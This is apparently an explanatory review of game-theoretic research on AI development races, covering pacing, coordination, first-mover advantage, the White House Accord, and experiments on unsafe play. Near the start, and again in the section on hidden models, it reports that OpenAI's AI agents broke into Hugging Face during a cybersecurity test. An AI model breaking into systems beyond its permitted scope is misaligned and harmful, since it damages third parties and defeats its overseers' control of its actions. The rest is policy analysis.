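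Over the year, more people in the industry called for pacing, or holding development below full speed so that safety work can keep up. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. In the same month, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported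 the idea.

The signatories of a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI conceded that no company or country would slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, reacted to the letter by writing, "They could just stop" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Could companies that care only about their own profits slow down together without a government forcing them to?

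### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

Transformer and Axios both describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. Two village shops face the same dilemma on Sundays if each would gain by opening while the other is closed, so both stay open even if both would be happier closed. But if the owners value a free Sunday more than the extra customers, they have a coordination problem, because each would gladly close as long as the other did and opens only for fear of losing regular customers.

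Hassabis's answer fits a coordination problem, in which each owner only needs to be confident that the other will close, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma an owner who promises to close has a reason to break the promise.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that the size of the danger determines which of the two situations the firms face. In their model, two firms improve a technology at the same speed until each stops for good. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

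In the simplest version, progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Suppose the rival has already stopped. If the firm continues for a short time dt, its future profits rise by a fraction α·dt, but with probability λ·dt it loses all of them, where λ is the hazard rate of a disaster. It should therefore stop once

α ≤ λ,

that is, once the proportional gain in profit is no larger than the hazard. (The discount rate doesn't appear because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.) Below this point, a firm continues even if its rival stops. Above it, a firm wants to stop if its rival does.

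### How far rivals go when they can see each other

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point where α equals λ. Neither needs an agreement or a promise to stop there, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument also works for more than two firms.

Stopping at that point can still be very dangerous. Suppose α is 0.5 a year and β is 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and rises by about half every year. (These numbers, and those in the next examples, are illustrative and do not come from Fudenberg and Koh.)

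| | When both firms stop | Hazard at that time | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | After 4.0 years | 0.5 a year | 63 percent |
| They decide together | After 1.7 years | 0.2 a year | 22 percent |

If the firms decided together, they would count the harm they do to each other's profits, so progress would be worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to them. The same externality makes firms overspend in patent races.

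Rivalry can also raise the value of progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms split a market according to how advanced they are. With one set of numbers from the example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years, but two equally advanced rivals may continue for about 3.5 years.

### When news travels slowly

A firm that stops first is in a bad position until its rival notices. Its products fall behind, and the rival's research still puts both firms at risk. Suppose the hazard is now constant at 0.6 a year, just high enough for the firms to want to stop together, and the discount rate is 0.3. (The model needs a discount rate above α − β, here 0.2, or the profits from racing could add up to an infinite amount.)

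| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 3.33 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it notices, after a year on average | 3.10 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival notices after a year on average | 1.97 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.43 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival notices after four years on average | 1.26 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.83 |

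If the rival would notice within a year on average, stopping first is better than racing forever. If it would take four years, it is not. The two are equally good when the average delay is

(λ − α + β) / (r·α),

which is about 2.7 years in this example. With a longer delay, racing forever is an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually. It is not the only equilibrium, so firms might still stop, but neither can gain by stopping alone.

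With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second, which gets it 3.10 instead of 1.97. Economists call this a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the firms go only slightly too far on average, because a firm gains little by holding out for a short time and every extra day of racing reduces its payoff.

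### A rival that might never stop

The discussion so far assumes each firm knows that its rival would rather stop than face disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also consider rivals that may be "crazy", meaning that they never stop no matter what happens. A firm that believes the danger is imaginary would act the same way. The economist Christian Catalini raised a similar doubt about the July letter when he asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves.

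If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. A firm that stops alone gets only 0.83 if its rival never follows, compared with 1.43 if it keeps racing, so it has to be fairly confident that its rival will follow before it stops.

Faster news doesn't always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

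| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Possible outcomes if both firms are willing to stop |
|---|---|
| More than 27 months | They stop together at once, or they race forever |
| 15 to 27 months | They race forever |
| Less than 15 months | Racing forever is no longer certain |

If the firms have agreed to stop on a certain day, each is tempted to keep going briefly to check whether the other has stopped. When news of a rival's decision travels slowly, a firm loses a lot by checking, so the firms may as well keep the agreement. When news travels somewhat faster, a firm loses little enough by checking that the temptation undermines the agreement. When news travels faster still, a firm can safely stop first because a willing rival will soon follow.

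Two firms that are willing to stop racing are likely to do so if they trust each other and quickly notice when a rival stops. If each firm thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and firms notice a stop after a year on average, two willing firms race forever at most 1.5 percent of the time. But if those beliefs are accurate, there is also a 19 percent chance that at least one firm would never stop, and monitoring cannot reduce that chance.

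### Keeping pace with safety

*Racing to Ruin* is about stopping for good, whereas Amodei and the letter's signatories called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh model pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. At full speed, capability rises by one unit a year. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises by g units a year, with g between 0 and 1.

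In this model, there is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both are at risk, and a pause doesn't end the risk until safety has caught up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ends as soon as both firms stop.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to let it.

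To compare the two, suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g·(α − β), but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the hazard. Pacing is at least as good for both firms if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, or about a 10 percent chance of disaster each year. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same formula works with the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

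### Why a better outcome may not happen

When this condition holds, joint pacing is an equilibrium, but the firms may still race. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 a year and the discount rate is again 0.3.

| What the firms do | Value to the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| It races, and its rival paces whatever happens | 10 |
| Both pace | 5 |
| Both race | 4 |
| It paces, and its rival races | 2 |

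If the firms had to choose once between pacing and racing, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is worth more whatever the rival does. But they can react to each other. If each firm starts racing as soon as the other does, the firm that starts first gets only 4 instead of 5. Pacing is therefore stable once both firms expect it.

Racing is also stable if each firm expects the other to race. Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows to the threshold avoids some danger until the rival overtakes it, but its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)·α, which is 0.25 a year here. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions.

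| Hazard above the threshold, in this example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.25 a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 a year | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. A public commitment might help even if nobody could enforce it, because it could change what each firm expects the other to do. Below 0.10 such a commitment would fail, since both firms would rather race.

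The firms also need to start close enough to safety. In this example, two level firms would both rather race on than wait if they are so far above the threshold that safety needs more than about a year to catch up. Even a one-year pause would carry a 14 percent risk of disaster.

A large lead causes a different problem, because a leader at the threshold has to let its rival catch up before they can pace together. In this example, it will do so only if its lead is less than about eleven months of full-speed work. Otherwise, it prefers to race on and keep its lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, a large lead makes the leader safer, because it can take more precautions and still finish first. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a leader that slows down gives up part of an advantage it could otherwise keep.

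Safety research can help or hurt, depending on what it changes. If it makes the threshold rise faster, the firms give up less growth by pacing. With g = 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits of the middle region fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. But if the research only lowers the hazard above the threshold, for example from 0.15 to 0.08, the firms can no longer sustain pacing, so they would race and face a 55 percent chance of disaster within ten years. This is risk compensation, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

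### What rivals cannot see

To allow for internal models that rivals haven't seen, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its technology. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

The longest delay at which pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the same example, it is as follows.

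| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | None |
| 0.11 a year | 4 months |
| 0.15 a year | 22 months |
| 0.20 a year | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work and reveal it before deployment.

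In several of the earlier models, teams sometimes take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are. When firms can change speed at any time, they can also use this information to reward restraint and punish cheating.

However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm before its release. If hidden models are dangerous, a company that secretly races also exposes itself to danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rivals may not learn of the danger in time to respond.

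### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan quantifies a similar problem with a model of the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of new AI systems and one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their combined expected profits.

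| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The common rule is close to a complete pause in capability research. Development continues only because Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes large.

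Racing companies go faster because they demand much more safety in return for a delay. Under a shared rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the equivalent of what the industry loses by waiting a month for its profits. A racing company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. The delay also makes the company less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which adds another 7.5 points and brings the total to about 8.3.

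Gan shows that the share of the problem attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which cause one removes first. If the contest disappears first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each company instead starts to count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The two causes strengthen each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger has less reason to hold back from pursuing the prize.

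| Share of the improvement due to removing the contest | Racing risk of 75 percent | Racing risk of 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91 percent | 69 percent |
| Contest removed second | 39 percent | 20 percent |
| Average of the two | 65 percent | 44 percent |

These percentages also depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chose the strength of the contest that, given his other assumptions, would make companies behave this way, so the model doesn't predict that they will race this fast. If real companies race because they think the danger is small, Gan would still be attributing their speed to the contest.

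The fit also fails for some plausible inputs. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, spending half the computing power on research is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the danger was 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys did not ask specifically about development at full speed.

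### One company or all of them

Gan finds that if only one company follows the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it. Restraint by one company still helps considerably in the model, but that company would gain by speeding up again.

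Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But in his model, each company chooses a constant research share and can't change it in response to its rivals, which rules out the reactions that sustain pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. So the two papers don't contradict each other. A voluntary pledge may work if companies can quickly see who breaks it and respond, but not if they set their plans independently.

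Complete and immediate publication would slow Gan's companies to the pace of the common rule because it would remove both causes of racing. If the contest ended but companies still worked separately, research would use 0.33 percent of computing power, more than five times the share under the common rule.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

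- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. It does not mention how fast companies may develop AI.

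Gan therefore expects the Accord not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. This follows almost directly from his model, where only expected profits affect a company's speed. The audits might still lead companies to take more care. If every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if companies didn't also respond by putting more computing power into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

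The Accord could also affect the race in a way that Gan doesn't model. If outside auditors told rivals how far each company's internal models had advanced, they would shorten the delay that makes pacing hard to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and an auditor who reports only to a company's own board gives rivals no reason to trust that company.

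Some critics suspect that large companies support such measures to protect themselves from smaller competitors. A rule on speed would be an agreement among competitors, and even the regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to Gan. His common rule is also based only on the companies' profits, which leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better AI, and everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm. Including customers would favour a faster pace, while including potential victims would favour a slower one, so the 69 months are not an estimate of the best pace for society.

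## Whether being first wins everything in AI

In Gan's model, companies race partly because the first to finish wins a prize for commercial leadership, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams race because they value their own success above a rival's. Both models assume that being first is an advantage. Whether it is in practice depends on how long an AI developer can keep a lead and what it gains while ahead.

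### Why a lead might last

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early lead could sustain itself. One, taken from the economists Korinek and Vipra, is that the company with the best AI can use it for its own research and so build the next model sooner. As evidence that this has begun, the paper cites Google's 2024 statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. But such tools widen a lead only if rivals don't have equally good ones.

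Customers could also keep a leader ahead. Their questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more customers, as the UK's competition authority argued in 2023. Choi and colleagues add that people may be reluctant to replace an AI assistant that has learned their habits. This is plausible, but Choi and colleagues don't measure how many customers stay. They also cite Hagiu and Wright's argument that customer data gives less of an advantage if rivals can obtain similar data or if more data soon stops helping.

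US officials often argue that a lead in AI would bring lasting national power. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI.

The best evidence for a durable national lead is in hardware. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. This may help American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it doesn't help any American company stay ahead of its American rivals.

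### Why a lead might not last

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that AI competition has no finish line. The space race had one, which was putting a person on the Moon. A country that leads in military AI has only a temporary advantage, because others can catch up. To make the advantage permanent, it would have to conquer its rivals, destroy their ability to do AI research, or threaten them into submission. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks.

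They also argue that a leader's progress helps its rivals. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors knew the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

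Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies are much harder to copy. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have given their developers decades-long leads, because copying them takes factories and practical experience as well as knowledge.

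They see few network effects in the consumer market. A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but an AI model can write a good letter even if it has only one customer. Many users also choose a model for its price or speed, so they don't necessarily pick the most capable one.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

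Companies have led for longer than these figures suggest, because the new leader sometimes comes from the same company as the old one. For example, o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, and together they kept OpenAI at the top for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts every change in first place, even when the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's lead by scoring only half a point higher.

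The top spot was still contested in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared it in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other that month.

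Different companies can also lead in different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra had the highest overall score, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If a lead grows through AI-assisted research, the software score may matter more than the overall one.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture assembly test on which it was about seven months, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

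Competition can stay intense even when leads are short. Epoch AI points out that when others catch up quickly, a company can't keep its market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It has to keep building better models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

### Why a later lead could be different

If AI-assisted research makes progress much faster, the same seven-week lead could become far more valuable. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is seven weeks ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 10 percent more capable than its rival's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's system is about three times as capable. The rival still reaches the leader's current level in seven weeks, but by then the leader will have improved further and may have used its advantage to win customers or weaken the rival.

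Arbel and Tokson reply that progress is unlikely to keep accelerating in this way, since research usually brings diminishing returns and AI companies will eventually run short of hardware and electricity. If progress slows, a seven-week lead brings less benefit. But past changes at the top of the index come from a period when people still did much of the research, so they can't show whether progress will slow once AI does most of it.

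Leaders could also make copying harder by using their best systems only for their own research, since distillation requires access to a model's answers. OpenAI has restricted one model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most of the index covers released models, so a company could have a long private lead that hardly appears in it.

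Test scores are also a poor guide to market share, because a company could fall to second place without losing many customers if switching is inconvenient. The short leads so far are good evidence that rivals can quickly match a released model, but weaker evidence that the first company to reach some future level of capability would gain no lasting advantage.

### When a head start makes firms release too early

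Choi and colleagues study what happens when a head start gives a firm an advantage but not the whole market. In their model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it privately. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product after the first period.

If both firms release at the same time, they split the market equally. If only one releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other enters, where k is between 50 and 100 percent.

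Suppose the market is worth 100 million dollars per period, and a firm that serves it alone with an unsafe product loses 120 million. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Choi and colleagues.) Each product has a 50 percent chance of being safe, so a firm that releases alone without testing expects to lose 10 million in the first period. If testing is perfect, waiting avoids this loss, and firms deciding together would both wait.

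But a firm that releases first may get a larger share later. If that share, k, is 80 percent, the firm earns 30 million more than it would from an equal split when both products are safe. If the products are unrelated, there is a 25 percent chance that both are safe, so the expected gain is 7.5 million. If they are identical, the chance is 50 percent and the expected gain is 15 million.

| What the firms do | Expected profit, unrelated products | Expected profit, identical products |
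|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 37.5 million | 25 million |
| Both release immediately | 32.5 million | 20 million |
| The firm releases immediately, its rival tests | 35 million | 30 million |
| The firm tests, its rival releases immediately | 30 million | 10 million |

If the firms' products are unrelated, they have a coordination problem and may both test or both release immediately. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the products are identical, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both release immediately.

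In general, the expected gain from a head start is

G = δ · p · (k − ½),

where p is the chance that both products are safe and δ is the weight of the second period compared with the first. Let F be the expected loss from releasing alone without testing. Both firms release immediately if G is larger than F. If G is between F/2 and F, they may both release or both test. If G is smaller than F/2, both test. The lower limit is F/2 because two firms that release together also share the expected loss.

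Firms are more likely to rush when their products are similar, because similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. A head start gives no advantage over a rival whose product is unsafe, since that rival never enters the market. The more alike the products are, the more likely a firm with a safe product is to face a competitor. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because many systems are built on a small number of underlying models.

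### When firms wait for someone else to go first

Similarity between products can also make firms wait. If tests miss some dangers, a firm can learn more by watching a rival release a similar product, without risking its own money.

Suppose the products are identical, the first firm keeps only 55 percent of the market, and private tests catch half of all unsafe products. If one firm releases immediately while the other watches, the first expects $17.5 million and the watcher expects $22.5 million. The watcher would expect only $20 million if it released too, so it waits. The first firm still releases immediately, because it would expect only $2.5 million if neither firm did.

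If tests catch 90 percent of unsafe products, neither firm wants to go first. Each then expects 19.3 million, slightly less than the 20 million it would get if both released immediately. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The delay lowers the firms' joint profits, but it may be good for everyone else if an unsafe product would do great harm.

The same increase in similarity can therefore encourage firms to rush when a head start is valuable and to wait when a rival's experience is more valuable. Choi and colleagues find that as products become more likely to be unsafe, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting too long. When the danger is very high, neither firm releases in the first period, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

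Choi and colleagues suggest making firms pay for more of the harm they cause. For example, a firm that receives a quarter of the total benefit from a safe product should pay for a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one. This would align the firms' joint interests with society's, but each could still gain by releasing before the other. The researchers therefore also recommend reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models.

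The model is more relevant to ordinary product failures than to the worst disasters, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. If one firm's mistake also destroys its rival, the rival can't learn from it.

### What haste requires

Firms can rush even when being first doesn't win everything. In the example with identical products and perfect tests, both firms release immediately whenever the first to release would keep more than 70 percent of the market. The other firm would then get up to 43 percent as much as the first in the second period. Fear of missing out can also lead firms to release immediately once the first firm's share exceeds 60 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that two states can sustain a pause more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller.

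Competitors may race for a first-mover advantage that isn't real, because they act on what they expect, like the structural biologists who overestimate how much being scooped would hurt them. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of an AI race may create one. If two countries each invest more because they believe the other is racing, each will see the other's investment as proof that it is.

Suppose the two firms with identical products and perfect tests believe the first to release will keep 80 percent of the market, when it would keep only 55 percent. If they knew the truth, both would test before releasing and expect 25 million dollars each. Instead, both release immediately and expect 20 million. They may never discover their mistake, because neither enters late and learns how much of the market it could still win.

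## How people, language models and AI companies behave in races

In most of the models so far, competitors work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever seems to be doing well. Researchers have since turned this model into a game and tested it on people and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

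### A race in rounds

In the model, two developers need W rounds to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. In each round, each developer plays safe, which costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The developers share a market income, b, in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2.

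Han and colleagues imagine a population of such developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more. Roughly, a strategy spreads if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to play safe or unsafe.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market income. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of work to a developer working at safe speed. An unsafe developer works one and a half times as fast, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it, before subtracting the expected loss from a setback.

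| Earnings per round | Setback risk 20% | Setback risk 60% | Setback risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

A safe developer earns 25 on average across the two kinds of rival. An unsafe one earns 90 when the risk is 20 percent, 45 when it is 60 percent and about 11 at the highest risk. Unsafe play therefore spreads when the risk is 20 or 60 percent. Once both developers play unsafe, each earns 60 at a risk of 20 percent, which is more than the 50 each would earn if both played safe. At a risk of 60 percent, each earns only 30.

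In general, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when (1 − p)·s is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads only when its average earnings are higher, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers cut corners although they would all earn more if they were all careful. Below 33 percent, speed is worth the risk, and forcing everyone to play safe would reduce developers' earnings. But Han and colleagues measure social welfare only by what the developers earn. They find the same limits when a setback also hits the other racers, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race. If a setback could injure the public, speed would be worth less than the formula implies.

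Retaliation doesn't prevent unsafe play in a short race. If a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, an unsafe rival will get ahead in the first round, stay ahead and take the prize.

In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), more competitors make the problem worse. The upper limit rises with the number of teams because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the upper limit in the example rises from 78 percent with two teams to 94 percent with five, while the lower limit stays at 33 percent.

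### When the finish is far away

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round and precautions cost each developer 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks, so both earn more by skipping precautions if the risk is below 50 percent. Retaliation works in a long race because a developer that copies its rival loses out only in the first round. Careful developers that retaliate become more common when the risk is above 50 percent, which is also when both developers are better off being careful.

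Developers can also be so careful that they earn less. Han and colleagues allow for outsiders who sometimes catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round. If outsiders catch half of all unsafe play in the example, safe play spreads however small the risk of a setback. But when that risk is below 33 percent, both developers would earn more if both were unsafe. Developers still avoid unsafe play because, if only one is caught, its rival gets its share of the market. The caught developer loses money, but the two developers' combined earnings don't fall. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

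Regulators would therefore need to know how long the race will last and how large the risk is, and developers disagree about both. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues model a race in which developers police each other. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the media, but this also slows the safe developer. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, safe play spreads in a short race whenever the risk is above the lower limit, which removes the dilemma. But punishment can also slow developers when the benefits of speed outweigh the risk. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge with careful rivals, don't have this drawback.

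Safety also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe play when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. When all developers have the same number of rivals, as on a square grid, the results hardly differ from those of the original model.

### How people played it

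In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. 340 people finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

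Unlike in the original model, moving faster did not bring the prize sooner, because the number of rounds didn't depend on the players' speed. Two players who both rushed gained a few extra points but risked losing everything.

| Expected points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
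| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player can also win a nine-round race by half a step with a single unsafe move if the opponent always plays safe. Even in the group with the highest risk, the chance of a setback is then only 10 percent, and the player can expect about 99 points. So it never makes sense for both players to play safe no matter what. Companies face a similar situation if skipping one test is enough to release first.

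People played unsafe in 64 percent of their decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Its players were more reckless than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

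Their second prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played unsafe. Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how they raced. In a later analysis of the same data, *Humans Are More Diverse* reports a correlation of −0.015.

After these two null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They had not planned these tests, so their findings are more likely to be due to chance.

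The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high. Someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would then do so about 70 percent of the time. Part of this pattern may exist because some pairs were more reckless from the start. For players who had just played safe, the ratio was about 1.9 in the main analysis. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs, it was only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

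Early moves mattered less. People who opened with an unsafe choice had about a third higher odds of making another one later, and the evidence for this weakened once the analysis accounted for more of the race's history.

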